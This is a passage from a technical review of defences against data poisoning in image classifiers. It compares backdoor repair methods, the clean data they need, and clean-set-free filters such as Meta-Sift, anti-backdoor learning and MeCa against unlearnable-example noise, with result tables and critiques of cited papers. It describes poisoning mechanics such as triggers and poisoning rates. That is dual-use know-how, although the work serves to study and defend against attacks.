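*MUBox* (2025), a framework for testing unlearning methods, also found that success depends on the type and setting of the poisoning. It includes an attack that changes the labels of 2,500 or 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images, a cruder way to corrupt ordinary learning. The method with the best balance between accuracy and removal was $\ell_1$-sparsity, which penalises the absolute size of the weights and so pushes many towards zero. This is the closest method to pruning in these unlearning studies. But it too relied on a list of the poisoned samples, so it doesn't show that pruning could repair a network trained on a fully perturbed dataset.

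### Availability in another sense

*Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2021) does test fine-pruning against an availability attack, but it uses "availability" in a different sense. The attack targets systems that use a certifier, which tries to prove that no change to an input within a given budget would alter the network's prediction. If the certifier can't prove this, the system abstains and passes the input to a fallback, such as a human operator. The attack makes the certifier fail whenever a trigger is present, so the fallback has to handle those inputs. The network becomes "unavailable" in the sense that the system can't use its answers.

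This attack has the structure of a backdoor, because the network works normally without the trigger. In the data-poisoning-only version, the poisoner adds training images, equal to 1% of the clean ones, with a white 4-by-4 patch and random labels. The network learns to make low-confidence predictions on anything with the patch. On handwritten digits, the attacked network still classified 98.4% of clean images correctly, and the certifier could verify 86.6% of its predictions. With the patch, the certifier could verify only 15.6%, compared with 88.3% for an unpoisoned network.

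Lorenz and colleagues then applied fine-pruning to the 128 neurons in the network's second-to-last layer, removing the least active ones.

| Neurons pruned | Clean accuracy | Clean predictions certified | Triggered accuracy | Triggered predictions certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.4% | 86.6% | 29.3% | 15.6% |
| 25% | 98.5% | 87.5% | 25.2% | 36.3% |
| 50% | 98.3% | 89.0% | 36.4% | 31.8% |
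| 75% | 97.8% | 90.8% | 63.6% | 38.0% |

They conclude that existing defences have little to no effect, which is too pessimistic about fine-pruning. Pruning more than doubled both the accuracy and the certified share on triggered images, though both remained far below the clean figures. The test also stopped at 75%, when clean accuracy had fallen by only 0.6 points. The trainer in Liu and colleagues' original experiments would have kept pruning until clean accuracy fell further. The network was also accurate on clean images from the start, so the experiment can't show what fine-pruning does for a network that isn't.

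The failure of a second defence, Neural Cleanse, is more relevant to unlearnable examples. It searches for a trigger and raises an alarm if one class needs a much smaller pattern than the others. Lorenz and colleagues found no such class, because their attack uses random labels and has no target. A third method, trojan network detection, failed for a similar reason, since the trigger changed the scores of all ten classes by about the same amount.

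Neural Cleanse would probably miss class-wise unlearnable noise. In a fully perturbed ten-class dataset, every class has its own small pattern, so no class would stand out even if the search found all ten patterns.

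## How much clean data the defences need, and whether the trainer can get it

Every repair in the previous section needs some images the trainer can trust. A few hundred are usually enough to repair a backdoored network. But if a trainer with a fully poisoned dataset finds plenty of clean images elsewhere, she can train on them and skip the repair. A repair is therefore useful to her only if she has enough clean images for it to work but too few to train on alone.

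### What each defence asks for

Researchers have tested backdoor defences with as few as 20 clean images and as many as 10,000.

| Defence | Use of the clean images | Number tested | Share of the training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) | To find sensitive neurons and delete them | 50, 500 or 5,000 | 0.1%, 1% or 10% |
| Neural attention distillation | To fine-tune a teacher network, then the original | 500, 2,500 or 10,000 | 1%, 5% or 20% |
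| Gradient-based pruning | To find the filters that matter most for triggered copies of the images | 20, 100 or 1,000 | 0.04%, 0.2% or 2% |
| Adaptive splitting | As seeds for sorting the training data into clean and suspect images | 100 (10 per class) | 0.2% |
| Neural Cleanse and I-BAU | To retrain the network with a reconstructed trigger on some of the images | 1,000 traffic signs | 2.6% |
| Last-layer refitting | To fit a new final layer | 5,000 | 10% |

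The traffic signs come from GTSRB, a German collection of 39,209 training images in 43 classes. All the other numbers refer to CIFAR-10.

In *Neural Attention Distillation*, Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021) used 5% of the training data as their standard clean set. Their method fine-tunes the backdoored network so that its layers respond most strongly to the same parts of each image as a teacher's layers do. The teacher is a copy of the backdoored network that has already been fine-tuned on the clean set. Across six backdoor attacks on a small network, the method lowered the average attack success rate from 99.04% to 7.22%, while clean accuracy fell by 2.66 points. With 1% of the data, the attacks still succeeded 35.93% of the time and clean accuracy fell by 4.69 points. With 20%, the success rate was close to zero.

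ANP works with less clean data. Wu and Wang repeated their main experiment with ten times as many clean images and with a tenth as many. The table shows the clean accuracy lost, in percentage points, and the remaining attack success rate, both averaged over their six backdoors.

| Clean images | ANP: accuracy lost | ANP: attack left | Fine-tuning: accuracy lost | Fine-tuning: attack left | Fine-pruning: accuracy lost | Fine-pruning: attack left |
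|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.5 | 1.9% | 6.9 | 2.1% | 7.2 | 2.2% |
| 500 | 1.5 | 1.2% | 3.5 | 12.4% | 2.0 | 21.3% |
| 50 | 6.5 | 2.1% | 5.1 | 43.6% | 3.6 | 34.2% |

With few clean images, ANP loses clean accuracy, whereas fine-tuning and fine-pruning leave more of the backdoor in place. ANP's ability to remove backdoors with few clean images is therefore of little use against availability poisoning, where there is no backdoor to remove and only clean accuracy matters.

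The results for 50 images are also slightly less solid than Wu and Wang suggest. They write that ANP always keeps the attack success rate below 5%, but their figure for the Blend backdoor is 5.70%, with a standard deviation of almost 9 points over five runs. Their BadNets result for 50 images looks like a copying error, because it is identical to the result for 500 images, including the standard deviation.

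Fine-tuning and fine-pruning lose more clean accuracy with 5,000 images than with 500. Wu and Wang conjecture that a network can easily overfit a small set while keeping most of its original accuracy. That helps when the original accuracy is 94%, but an availability-poisoned network starts at perhaps 20%, and its accuracy will stay low if fine-tuning on a few images hardly changes its behaviour.

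### Twenty images, or a thousand

Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks through Gradient-Based Model Pruning*, argue that even 1% of a large training set may be more than a trainer can get. They point out that percentages make datasets of different sizes hard to compare, so they count clean images per class instead. They gave each defence 2, 10 or 100 images per class and ran it five times, with a different random draw each time. The results below are for BadNets on CIFAR-10, with standard deviations. Before repair, the network had 91.82% clean accuracy and a 94.76% attack success rate.

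| Defence | Accuracy, 20 images | Attack success, 20 images | Accuracy, 100 images | Attack success, 100 images | Accuracy, 1,000 images | Attack success, 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANP | 84.38 ± 1.05 | 2.38 ± 2.68 | 84.15 ± 0.97 | 0.10 ± 0.12 | 84.99 ± 1.24 | 0.02 ± 0.02 |
| Fine-tuning | 57.53 ± 24.27 | 22.86 ± 30.40 | 84.21 ± 3.91 | 38.24 ± 25.64 | 89.59 ± 0.40 | 1.81 ± 0.66 |
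| Attention distillation | 32.72 ± 15.53 | 10.76 ± 14.41 | 81.30 ± 5.60 | 19.04 ± 18.32 | 88.16 ± 0.51 | 1.81 ± 0.69 |
| Gradient-based pruning | 88.82 ± 2.06 | 13.19 ± 6.81 | 90.02 ± 0.48 | 8.72 ± 9.69 | 90.91 ± 0.56 | 7.30 ± 2.37 |

Accuracy hardly depends on which clean images the trainer has when there are 1,000 of them, but with only 20, fine-tuning could leave a fairly good network or a useless one, depending on the images. Attention distillation seems to remove much of the backdoor with 20 images, but only because the network then misclassifies most images.

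ANP's clean accuracy varies little, but its effect on the backdoor depends on the attack. Against the Blend backdoor, the remaining attack success rate was 47.13 ± 23.59% with 20 images, 12.36 ± 9.63% with 100 and 3.59 ± 1.33% with 1,000.

In Dunnett and colleagues' tests, ANP also lost about seven points of accuracy on BadNets at every sample size, whereas in Wu and Wang's it lost less than one with 5,000 images. Dunnett and colleagues used the default settings of a benchmark's code, reasoning that a trainer usually can't tune them. The defaults may prune more than necessary. If so, more clean images would not recover the lost accuracy unless the trainer also changed the settings.

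Gradient-based pruning needs clean images and a copy of each one with the trigger added, so the trainer must first reconstruct the trigger. Availability poisoning has no trigger, so the method can't be applied to it in this form.

The trainer also has to set aside part of a small clean set to check the result. With two images per class, Dunnett and colleagues used one for the repair and the other for validation. Ten validation images give only a rough estimate of accuracy. If the true accuracy is 20%, the standard error is about 13 percentage points.

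### What "clean" has to mean

Clean data must meet four conditions. There must be enough images, their labels must be correct, they must resemble the images the network will be used on, and the trainer must know that nobody has poisoned them. Wu and Wang's clean set, held out from CIFAR-10, met all four automatically. A real trainer's data may meet only some of them.

Correct labels are probably the easiest to get, since anyone can label a photograph of a truck.

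Resemblance is a matter of degree, as Huang and colleagues found when they tested the network from their face-recognition experiment on face verification. This task uses the network's features for two photographs to decide whether both show the same person. The network still verified faces well for the 50 people whose photographs carried noise, though less well than for the others. It had learned from thousands of unprotected faces how to describe a face in general. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work in which about a quarter as many people were enough to train a good feature extractor.

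Adding noise to every face in the training set made verification fail too. The area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a matching pair scores higher than a mismatched one, fell from 0.9975 to 0.5321, where random guessing would give 0.5.

Clean images of people, or perhaps objects, that the trainer doesn't want to classify can still help a model learn useful features, but they can't teach it which label those features belong to. A trainer who wants to classify birds, and whose bird photographs all carry noise, needs clean photographs of birds even if she has many clean photographs of trucks.

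The hardest condition is knowing that the images are unpoisoned.

### ANP with the shortcut in its clean set

Suppose the trainer sets aside 500 scraped images as clean data for ANP, but they carry the same noise as the rest. Her network classifies nearly all of them correctly by relying on the noise, so ANP's objective protects the neurons that respond to it. The neurons that respond to real content contribute little to these predictions and get little protection. In the worst case, ANP removes what little the network has learned about real content and keeps its reliance on the noise, while accuracy on the 500 images stays very high.

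For the two-input classifier from the previous section, $z=0.1c+s$, deleting the shortcut $s$ lowers the average logistic loss on clean images from 0.76 to 0.65. On contaminated images, where $s$ equals the label $y$, deleting it raises the average loss from about 0.29 to 0.65.

If a share $q$ of the clean set is contaminated, keeping the shortcut gives an average loss of

$$0.29\,q+0.76\,(1-q).$$

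This falls below 0.65 once $q$ exceeds about a quarter, and keeping the shortcut then gives the lower loss. Deleting the shortcut gives the higher accuracy until about two-thirds of the set is contaminated, because the classifier gets all the contaminated images and 54% of the clean ones right with the shortcut, against 84% of both without it. A trainer who suspects that her clean set is contaminated should therefore choose among pruned networks by accuracy instead of loss.

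In this example, a backdoor's $s$ is zero on clean images, so the loss on them is the same whether the backdoor is kept or deleted. A single triggered image with the poisoner's label is then enough to make the ordinary loss favour keeping it. ANP's perturbation term would still favour deleting it, so one image might not be enough in practice. But the example suggests that backdoor repair is more sensitive to a few bad images than availability repair would be, because there the remaining clean images favour deleting the shortcut.

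### How little poison is enough

Tests of other defences fit this pattern. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) tested five defences that rely on a clean set, after adding some poisoned images to that set. They didn't test ANP.

| Defence | Images in the clean set | Result with a pure clean set | Bad images put in | Result with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector | 100 | Finds 99.95% of poisoned images | 1 | Finds 3.11% |
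| MNTD | 1,000 | AUC of 0.999 | 10 | AUC of 0.628 |
| I-BAU | 1,000 | Attack success rate of 12.58% | 8 | 81.82% |
| Neural Cleanse | 1,000 | Attack success rate of 18.83% | 30 | 62.67% |
| Meta-Weight-Net | 100 | Clean accuracy of 91.18% | 20 | 81.84% |

The frequency detector looks for poisoned images in a dataset, and MNTD looks for backdoored networks. With one bad image in its clean set, the frequency detector finds far fewer than half of the poisoned images, the share that guessing would find. I-BAU and Neural Cleanse both add a reconstructed trigger to some clean images and retrain the network to ignore it. Zeng and colleagues suggest that I-BAU is more fragile than Neural Cleanse because it adds the trigger to fewer images, so poisoned images more easily outweigh them.

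According to their abstract, performance deteriorates dramatically when less than 1% of the clean set is poisoned. In the table, that is strictly true only of I-BAU, whose clean set was 0.8% poisoned. The share was exactly 1% for two other defences, 3% for Neural Cleanse and 20% for Meta-Weight-Net.

Meta-Weight-Net is the closest of the five to an availability repair, because it aims to raise clean accuracy. It weights each training image so that the resulting network does well on the clean set. Zeng and colleagues tested it on data with 20% random labels, where ordinary training reached 69.99%. Even with a fifth of its clean set mislabelled, it kept more than half of its gain. This is some evidence that a repair aimed at clean accuracy tolerates more contamination, though wrong labels differ from hidden noise. This tolerance does not help if all the "clean" images carry the shortcut, as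 they would in a set held out from fully poisoned data.

### Sorting the images by eye

A trainer might hope to check a few hundred images herself. Zeng and colleagues tested manual checking with 48 professional image labellers. They made 16 datasets, each with 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, 100 of which were poisoned. Three people inspected each dataset and marked the images they thought were manipulated or mislabelled.

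The inspectors missed about 8% of the poisoned images with only a wrong label, about 11% of those with both a wrong label and a trigger, and over 86% of those with only changed pixels. Picking images at random would have missed about 90%. The inspectors also flagged 9.13% of the clean images as poisoned.

The attacks that change only the pixels didn't include unlearnable examples, but some could change each pixel value by up to 16 levels, twice the usual limit for unlearnable noise, so the inspectors would probably have done no better with fainter noise. But CIFAR-10 images are tiny, and Zeng and colleagues leave open whether people do better at higher resolutions.

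They also tried five automatic methods, which rank images by how unusual they look or how quickly a network learns them. Each method let poisoned images through under some attacks, and they often did worse than random selection.

### Meta-Sift

The alternative that Zeng and colleagues propose, Meta-Sift, rests on the idea that a network trained only on clean images should do badly on poisoned ones. It looks for a part $B$ of the dataset such that a network trained on $B$ has the highest possible loss on the rest:

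$$\max_B\ \sum_{z\notin B}\mathcal{L}(\theta^*(B),z)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\theta^*(B)=\arg\min_\theta\sum_{z\in B}\mathcal{L}(\theta,z).$$

$B$ must contain the same number of images from every class and at least half the dataset. The size requirement reflects an assumption that most images in each class are clean. Without it, the poisoned part would be as good a candidate for $B$ as the clean part.

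Trying every possible split is out of the question, so Meta-Sift approximates the search as follows.

1. Train a classifier for one pass through the whole dataset.
2. Make a second pass with a small additional network that turns each image's loss into a weight between 0 and 1. The classifier learns mainly from images with high weights, and the small network adjusts the weights in search of a better split.
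3. Repeat this with different random seeds, usually five times.
4. Show each of the resulting classifiers randomly cropped, rotated, flipped and blurred copies of the images, average the weights, and keep the images with the highest weights in each class.

On CIFAR-10, this method takes under ten minutes. Zeng and colleagues used it to select 1,000 images under 12 attacks, and none of the selected images was poisoned. That remained true when they poisoned 40% of the dataset or of the target class. Defences that used the selected images worked about as well as they did with a truly clean set, and I-BAU worked slightly better.

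The method failed at 50% poisoning. Depending on the attack, about 12% to 32% of the images the method selected from the affected classes were poisoned, enough to ruin most of the defences in the table above. Zeng and colleagues regard this case as impractical because an attacker would struggle to alter half of a large web-scraped dataset. That is reasonable for backdoors, but availability poisoners typically alter all the data they control, which may be the whole dataset.

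When every image carries noise, no subset of the data is clean. Meta-Sift would still return 1,000 images, because it ranks the images and takes the top of the ranking, and the trainer could not tell from the output that these were poisoned too.

When between 50% and 100% of the training images are poisoned, the method might keep the poisoned majority and reject the clean minority. It selects images so that a network trained on them has a high loss on the rest, and a network trained on unlearnable examples has a high loss on clean images. This is a deduction from the objective, and nobody appears to have tested it.

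Error-minimising noise could also be a problem at lower rates, because a network trained on clean images may easily classify a correctly labelled image of a bird with a little noise added. Zeng and colleagues tested a similar case, in which an attacker who knows about Meta-Sift adds further noise to the poisoned images to minimise their loss on a cleanly trained network. This lowered the average loss from 5.135 to 0.0015. The poisoned images got higher weights, but all 1,000 images that Meta-Sift selected were still clean.

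The result is encouraging for datasets in which only a minority of images carry noise. But the poisons tested were mislabelled images and backdoor samples, and the added noise largely or almost completely disabled two of the three attacks, so the test is weak evidence about noise that is itself the attack.

Clean data is also harder to select when individuals poison their own photographs. If 50 people have added noise to all of theirs, only a small share of the dataset is poisoned, but those 50 classes contain no clean images. Meta-Sift takes the same number of images from every class, so it would select poisoned photographs of the very people the trainer needs clean photographs of.

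### Training on the clean images alone

Repairing a backdoored network is clearly worthwhile. Wu and Wang's networks averaged 87.5% clean accuracy after ANP repaired them with only 50 clean images, while Yu, Zhang and colleagues got 82.6% by training a ResNet-18 on 5,000 clean images alone.

An availability-poisoned network has no high accuracy to preserve, so a transferred defence has to beat two simple alternatives, training a new network on the clean images alone or training on the clean and poisoned images together. Huang and colleagues compared these two alternatives on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and error-minimising noise.

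| Clean images | Poisoned images | Clean images alone | With sample-wise poisoned images | With class-wise poisoned images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 10,000 | 93.75% | 94.38% | 94.24% |
| 30,000 | 20,000 | 92.56% | 93.10% | 92.99% |
| 20,000 | 30,000 | 89.77% | 91.90% | 91.10% |
| 10,000 | 40,000 | 84.30% | 86.85% | 87.23% |
| 0 | 50,000 | – | 19.93% | 16.42% |

Adding the poisoned images raised accuracy in all eight comparisons, by 0.4 to 2.9 points, although Huang and colleagues stress how similar the columns are and conclude that the poisoned images contribute nothing to training. With 10,000 clean images, adding 40,000 poisoned with sample-wise noise raised accuracy by 2.55 points, about a quarter of the 10.65 points that 40,000 more clean images would have added. A trainer with a fair number of clean images should therefore keep the poisoned ones too.

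Qin and colleagues also poisoned between 20% and 80% of CIFAR-10, using error-minimising noise and three other attacks, and found that the attacks lost most of their effect when the poisoning rate was small. The weakness therefore isn't limited to error-minimising noise.

Accuracy falls most steeply at poisoning rates higher than either experiment tested. Yu, Zhang and colleagues, using a different kind of noise, still got 85.2% with 90% of the images perturbed, but accuracy is usually below 25% when all of them are. Somewhere between those two rates, the network stops learning from the clean images. The clean sets used in backdoor research fall within this range. Adding 500 clean images to CIFAR-10's 50,000 poisoned ones would make the mixture about 99% poisoned, and adding 50 would make it 99.9%. Measuring accuracy at these rates, with and without showing the network the clean images more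 often than the others, would take little compute.

There are also few results for training on very small clean sets. Yu, Zhang and colleagues give a figure for 5,000 images, and Li and colleagues give results for 2,500. While looking for better teachers for attention distillation, Li and colleagues trained five small networks, which reached between 61.21% and 64.53% accuracy. This is nearly 20 points lower than the figure for 5,000 images, partly because the networks were smaller and probably also because training was shorter. Accuracy would presumably be well below 60% with 500 images, and perhaps not far above chance with 50, or five per class.

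### When a repair could be worth having

Training from scratch on 5,000 clean images alone gives over 80% accuracy. Refitting the last layer with the same number gave about 70% at best, and only for targeted adversarial poisoning (TAP). Full fine-tuning has no clear advantage over training from scratch either.

With around 500 clean images, repairing a network poisoned by TAP may work better than training a new one, because a network trained on so few images performs poorly. Fitting a new final layer to 500 images instead of 5,000 would give an accuracy below 70%, perhaps much lower, but that might still beat a new network trained on the same 500. Repair looks unlikely to help against error-minimising noise with any number of clean images, since refitting a ResNet-18 did hardly better than random features even with 5,000.

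These comparisons assume that the trainer has only the finished network. If she still has the poisoned images, she can process them and retrain. Qin and colleagues got between 68.72% and 85.44% accuracy on their nine attacks by compressing the training images as JPEGs, with no clean images. A repair that needs 500 clean images and recovers 60% would be worse than retraining on the compressed images. A trainer who can start from a pretrained network may also need far fewer clean images, unless the poisoner has planned for that.

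A clean set of only 50 images is unlikely to be enough for a repair and is probably best used to measure accuracy. In Qin and colleagues' tests, converting the training images to greyscale restored accuracy to 92.03% under error-minimising noise but left it at 11.01% under TAP, while JPEG compression gave 84.08% under TAP. A trainer who doesn't know which poison she is facing can try both and test the results on her 50 clean images. At 80% accuracy the standard error is under six points, which is small enough to tell 11% from 84%.

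### Where the clean images could come from

The most trustworthy source of clean data is photographs the trainer takes herself, because nobody else has touched them and she can label them as she takes them. However, they may not resemble the data the network will be used on. Photographs of birds or trucks taken with one phone, in one town and one season, would be a narrow sample, and a network repaired with them could fit those conditions instead of the classes.

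Older data avoid some of this problem. The earliest attack in Qin and colleagues' benchmark dates from 2019, so image collections assembled before then are very unlikely to contain unlearnable noise. However, they contain no examples of people, products or places that have appeared since.

A third possibility is to buy or license images. Zeng and colleagues count data bought from vendors as untrusted, which is reasonable for backdoors. Availability poisoning is easier to rule out, because the trainer can train a network on the licensed images and test it on a few dozen photographs of her own. If accuracy is normal, the images have not been made unlearnable in any way that matters to her, though they may still contain a backdoor.

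A few hundred clean images are easy to collect for CIFAR-10. One person could photograph and label 500 cars, cats and ships in a few days, so the need for clean data would be a weak objection to a repair that required no more than that. But by the same reasoning, 5,000 images are also easy to collect, and with that many the repair is no longer worthwhile.

The amount of clean data needed also grows with the number of classes. Fifty images per class come to 500 on CIFAR-10, 50,000 on the full 1,000-class ImageNet, and more than half a million for the 10,575 people in Huang and colleagues' face dataset. Even one image of a rare disease or a restricted site is hard to obtain.

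In the face-recognition case, the trainer may not be able to buy the clean images she needs, because they are ordinary photographs of people who have added noise to every picture they publish. She could look for pictures posted before they started adding noise, or taken by their friends. If she found enough, she could train on those directly without any repair, and the people's attempt to keep their faces out of the network would have failed.

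## Backdoor defences that need no clean set

Some backdoor defences need no trusted images. They work during training, on the poisoned data itself, and rely on an assumption about how poisoned images differ from clean ones, such as that the network might learn them faster or represent them in an unusual way. This would suit a trainer who has only a scraped dataset. But these defences find poisoned images by comparing them with clean ones in the same dataset, and a fully poisoned dataset has no clean ones.

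### Anti-backdoor learning

Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine backdoors and tracked the training loss on poisoned and clean images separately. The loss on the poisoned images always fell much faster. For six of the nine, it was almost zero after two passes through the data.

Li, Koren and colleagues found that stopping after about five epochs and throwing away the images with the lowest loss doesn't work. Some poisoned images still have a high loss at that point, and certain backdoors need only 50 or 100 images to succeed. If the trainer waits longer, many clean images have a low loss too.

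Their method, anti-backdoor learning, stops the loss on clean images from falling that far. For the first 20 of 100 epochs, it minimises the average of

$$\mathrm{sign}(\ell-\gamma)\cdot\ell,$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on one image and $\gamma$ is 0.5. While an image's loss is above 0.5, training lowers it as usual. Once the loss drops below 0.5, the sign flips and training pushes it back up. Clean images hover around the threshold, but the loss on triggered images falls so quickly that many of them get past it.

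After epoch 20, the trainer isolates the 1% of images with the lowest loss. For the rest of the training, she minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{rest}}[\ell]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{isolated}}[\ell],$$

which lowers the loss on most of the data and raises it on the isolated images. She doesn't have to find every poisoned image, because they all share a trigger and a target class. To get 500 stamped trucks and birds wrong, the network has to stop treating the stamp as a sign of "plane", and this also weakens the effect of the 4,500 stamped images that are still in the training set.

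Across ten backdoors on CIFAR-10, the method lowered the average attack success rate from 97.73% to 7.69%, and clean accuracy was about a percentage point higher than without it. Li, Koren and colleagues also tested much higher poisoning rates, which matter more for a comparison with availability poisoning, while still isolating only 1% of the images.

| Backdoor | Attack left, 10% poisoned | Attack left, 50% poisoned | Attack left, 70% poisoned | Clean accuracy, 10% poisoned | Clean accuracy, 70% poisoned |
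|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 3.04% | 4.98% | 5.02% | 86.11% | 70.11% |
| Trojan | 3.81% | 16.11% | 29.29% | 87.46% | 68.79% |
| Blend | 16.23% | 27.28% | 62.28% | 84.06% | 64.43% |
| Dynamic (a different trigger for each image) | 18.46% | 25.74% | 69.36% | 85.34% | 62.09% |

The method works even when most of the data is poisoned if the trigger is a simple patch, but not if the trigger is spread over the image or varies between images. Li, Koren and colleagues remark that nobody should train on a dataset that is 70% poisoned anyway. This is sensible advice for backdoors, but it does not address availability poisoning, which usually affects 100% of the data.

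### When every image is easy

They tested only backdoors, so what follows about unlearnable examples is a deduction from how the method works.

If every image carries error-minimising noise, the loss falls quickly on all of them. As with Meta-Sift, the trainer still gets a selection, but the 500 isolated images are no more poisoned than the other 49,500. They might be the images with the strongest noise or the most typical content.

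Raising the loss on those 500 images would probably achieve little. The nearest evidence comes from a dataset with no poison in it. When Li, Koren and colleagues ran their method on clean CIFAR-10, it isolated and unlearned 1% of the images, and clean accuracy fell only from 89.12% to 88.41%. The network evidently kept what it had learned from the other 99%. In a fully poisoned dataset, the other 99% also contain the noise, so the network would probably still rely on it.

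The first stage is more likely to work when only part of the dataset is poisoned. If half the images carry error-minimising noise, the images with the lowest loss should nearly all come from that half. This stage would work less well for poisons that networks learn slowly, such as some adversarial-example noise.

Even then, the second stage doesn't suit unlearnable examples. Raising the loss on a stamped truck corrects the network because the truck's label is wrong. But a noisy bird is labelled correctly, so raising its loss trains the network against the bird's real features as well as the noise. The trainer would do better to remove or process the isolated images, and she would have to isolate far more than 1%.

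### Outliers and stable predictions

Some older filters use the network's internal features instead of its loss. For each label, the spectral signatures method finds the direction in which the images' features vary most and removes the images furthest out along it. Activation clustering splits the features of each class into two groups and treats the smaller one as suspect. Both methods assume that the poisoned images are a minority within the class and have different features from the clean ones.

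Neither condition holds in a fully poisoned dataset. The direction of greatest variation among 5,000 noisy bird images may just separate flying birds from perching ones, and the images left after removing the outliers would still be poisoned. The second condition is doubtful even for backdoors. When Li, Koren and colleagues used the two filters to pick out 1% of CIFAR-10, both did well on BadNets and Trojan but poorly on four other backdoors. The researchers attribute the poor results to triggers that cover the whole image, as unlearnable noise usually does.

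Pu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mellivora Capensis*, start from a different observation, that a backdoored network's prediction on a triggered image is hard to change. Their method, MeCa, covers a random patch of each image with a perturbation $\delta$ computed from the network's gradient and measures

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(f(x),\ f\left((1-m)\,x+m\,\delta\right)\right),$$

where $m$ is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the predicted probabilities have changed. On clean images they tend to change a lot. On triggered images they mostly stay put.

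The two groups overlap, so MeCa separates them over several rounds. In each round, it takes the images with the largest changes as probably clean and trains the network to misclassify them, while continuing to train it on the rest. By the end, the network responds to the trigger but has lost most of its ability to classify images by their ordinary content. MeCa then assumes that every image this network misclassifies is clean, and trains a new network on those images.

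Pu and colleagues tested MeCa against eight backdoors that altered 5% of CIFAR-10. It lowered the average attack success rate from 74.45% to 0.33% and clean accuracy from 85.81% to 84.29%. The attack success rate was zero for the seven backdoors they tried at poisoning rates of 10%, 15% and 20%. Clean accuracy fell much more on Imagenette, a ten-class set of fewer than 10,000 larger photographs, dropping from an average of 94.14% to 70.20% across five backdoors.

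They also ran anti-backdoor learning, using the same settings against every attack because a trainer wouldn't know which attack she faced. The average attack success rate was still 28.72% on CIFAR-10 and 60.49% on Imagenette, so the low rates in the original paper may depend on tuning, and each group got its best results with its own method.

Pu and colleagues support their observation with a proof, but it covers the limit in which there are as many poisoned images as clean ones, and their experiments stop at 20% poisoned images. Neither covers a dataset that is entirely poisoned. On such a dataset, MeCa would still choose some images as probably clean and train the network to misclassify them. It would then label those images clean because the network misclassifies them, so the new network would learn only from poisoned images.

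### Sorting a mixed dataset

MeCa's last step should also work on unlearnable examples if they are mixed with clean images. A network that has learned the noise rather than the content will classify the noisy images correctly and misclassify the clean ones. Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) base their detector in *Unlearnable Examples Detection via Iterative Filtering* on this idea, though they arrive at it differently.

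They first trained a network on half of an equal mixture of clean and unlearnable images and tested it on the other half. For error-minimising noise and the one-pixel shortcut, accuracy on the unlearnable test images was close to 100% within a few epochs. Accuracy on the clean test images also rose, though more slowly, so a single round of training doesn't separate the two groups well. Iterative filtering widens the gap.

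1. Split the dataset into random halves, train a new classifier on one half, stop early, and test it on the other.
2. Give each image that the classifier gets wrong a new label, so that a misclassified "bird" becomes a "clean bird". CIFAR-10 now has up to 20 classes.
3. Repeat with a new split. The classifier now learns to call clean birds "clean birds", so it gets more of the remaining clean images wrong, while the noise still leads it to "bird".
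4. Once during the process, train a classifier only on images that have kept their original labels. If it recognises a relabelled image, restore that image's label.
5. Stop when a round relabels fewer than 2% of the images. Those that still have their original labels count as poisoned.

The extra classes matter most. Without them, average detection accuracy on error-minimising noise fell from 94.3% to 85.3%.

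Yu, Zheng and colleagues poisoned between 20% and 80% of CIFAR-10. The table shows the share of images that their method classified correctly as clean or poisoned. The second column shows the share a trainer would classify correctly by putting every image in the larger group.

| Share poisoned | All images in one group | Error-minimising | One-pixel shortcut | Separable patch noise | Robust error-minimising | Autoregressive |
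|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 83.3% | 91.1% | 79.3% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| 40% | 60% | 88.9% | 92.9% | 80.2% | 82.2% | 60.0% |
| 60% | 60% | 95.9% | 95.3% | 94.0% | 85.0% | 40.8% |
| 80% | 80% | 98.1% | 96.0% | 96.1% | 90.5% | 82.4% |

Detection works well when most of the images are poisoned, which is where backdoor filters struggle. At 20%, the method does no better than calling everything clean for three of the five poisons. It hardly works at all on autoregressive noise, which Yu, Zheng and colleagues put down to its not being linearly separable. (They also report an average of two error rates, but under the definitions they give, those rates don't match the accuracies, so the table leaves them out.)

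They used two backdoor detectors as baselines. TeCo corrupts an image at increasing strength, for example by blurring it, and checks whether different corruptions change the prediction at about the same strength. Its accuracy was between 48.5% and 56.6% in every CIFAR-10 test, which is close to chance. Yu, Zheng and colleagues suggest that a backdoor trigger changes the prediction from one class to another, whereas unlearnable noise may not change it. This fits the difference in labels. When corruption destroys the trigger on a stamped truck, the prediction goes from "plane" back to "truck". When it destroys the noise on a bird, the prediction can stay "bird", provided the network has learned some content from the clean part of the data.

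The other baseline, Deep k-NN, checks whether an image's label agrees with those of the images whose features are most similar. When error-minimising noise had been added to 40% of the images, it correctly identified 69.9% of all images as clean or poisoned. It identified 74.4% correctly when 60% were poisoned, but only 43.2% when 80% were. Yu, Zheng and colleagues conclude that the method fails when poisoned images heavily outnumber clean ones. With 20% or 80% of the images poisoned, it was never more accurate than putting every image in the same group, with any of the poisons tested.

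Iterative filtering should correctly handle a dataset in which every image is poisoned, though they didn't test this. Anti-backdoor learning and MeCa rank the images and take one end of the ranking, so they always select some images. Iterative filtering instead counts how many held-out images the classifier gets wrong. If all the images carry learnable noise, the classifier should get almost none wrong, so the filtering should relabel fewer than 2% and stop after the first round with everything marked as poisoned.

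### Recognising a fully poisoned dataset

Zhu, Yu and Gao address that case with detectors that test the dataset as a whole. The user needs no clean images, only a rough idea of how hard the task should be.

The first detector trains a network that is too simple to do well on real photographs. If its accuracy on the training images is above 70%, the trainer should assume that they contain an artificial cue. The second trains a ResNet-18 on images darkened or brightened by the half-range shift and tests it on held-out images with normal brightness, where accuracy above 70% is again suspicious. The table compares clean CIFAR-10 with six poisoned versions, including both kinds of error-minimising noise.

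| Test | Clean CIFAR-10 | Six poisoned versions |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 46.53% | 78.49% to 100% |
| Two-layer network | 57.33% | 97.52% to 99.98% |
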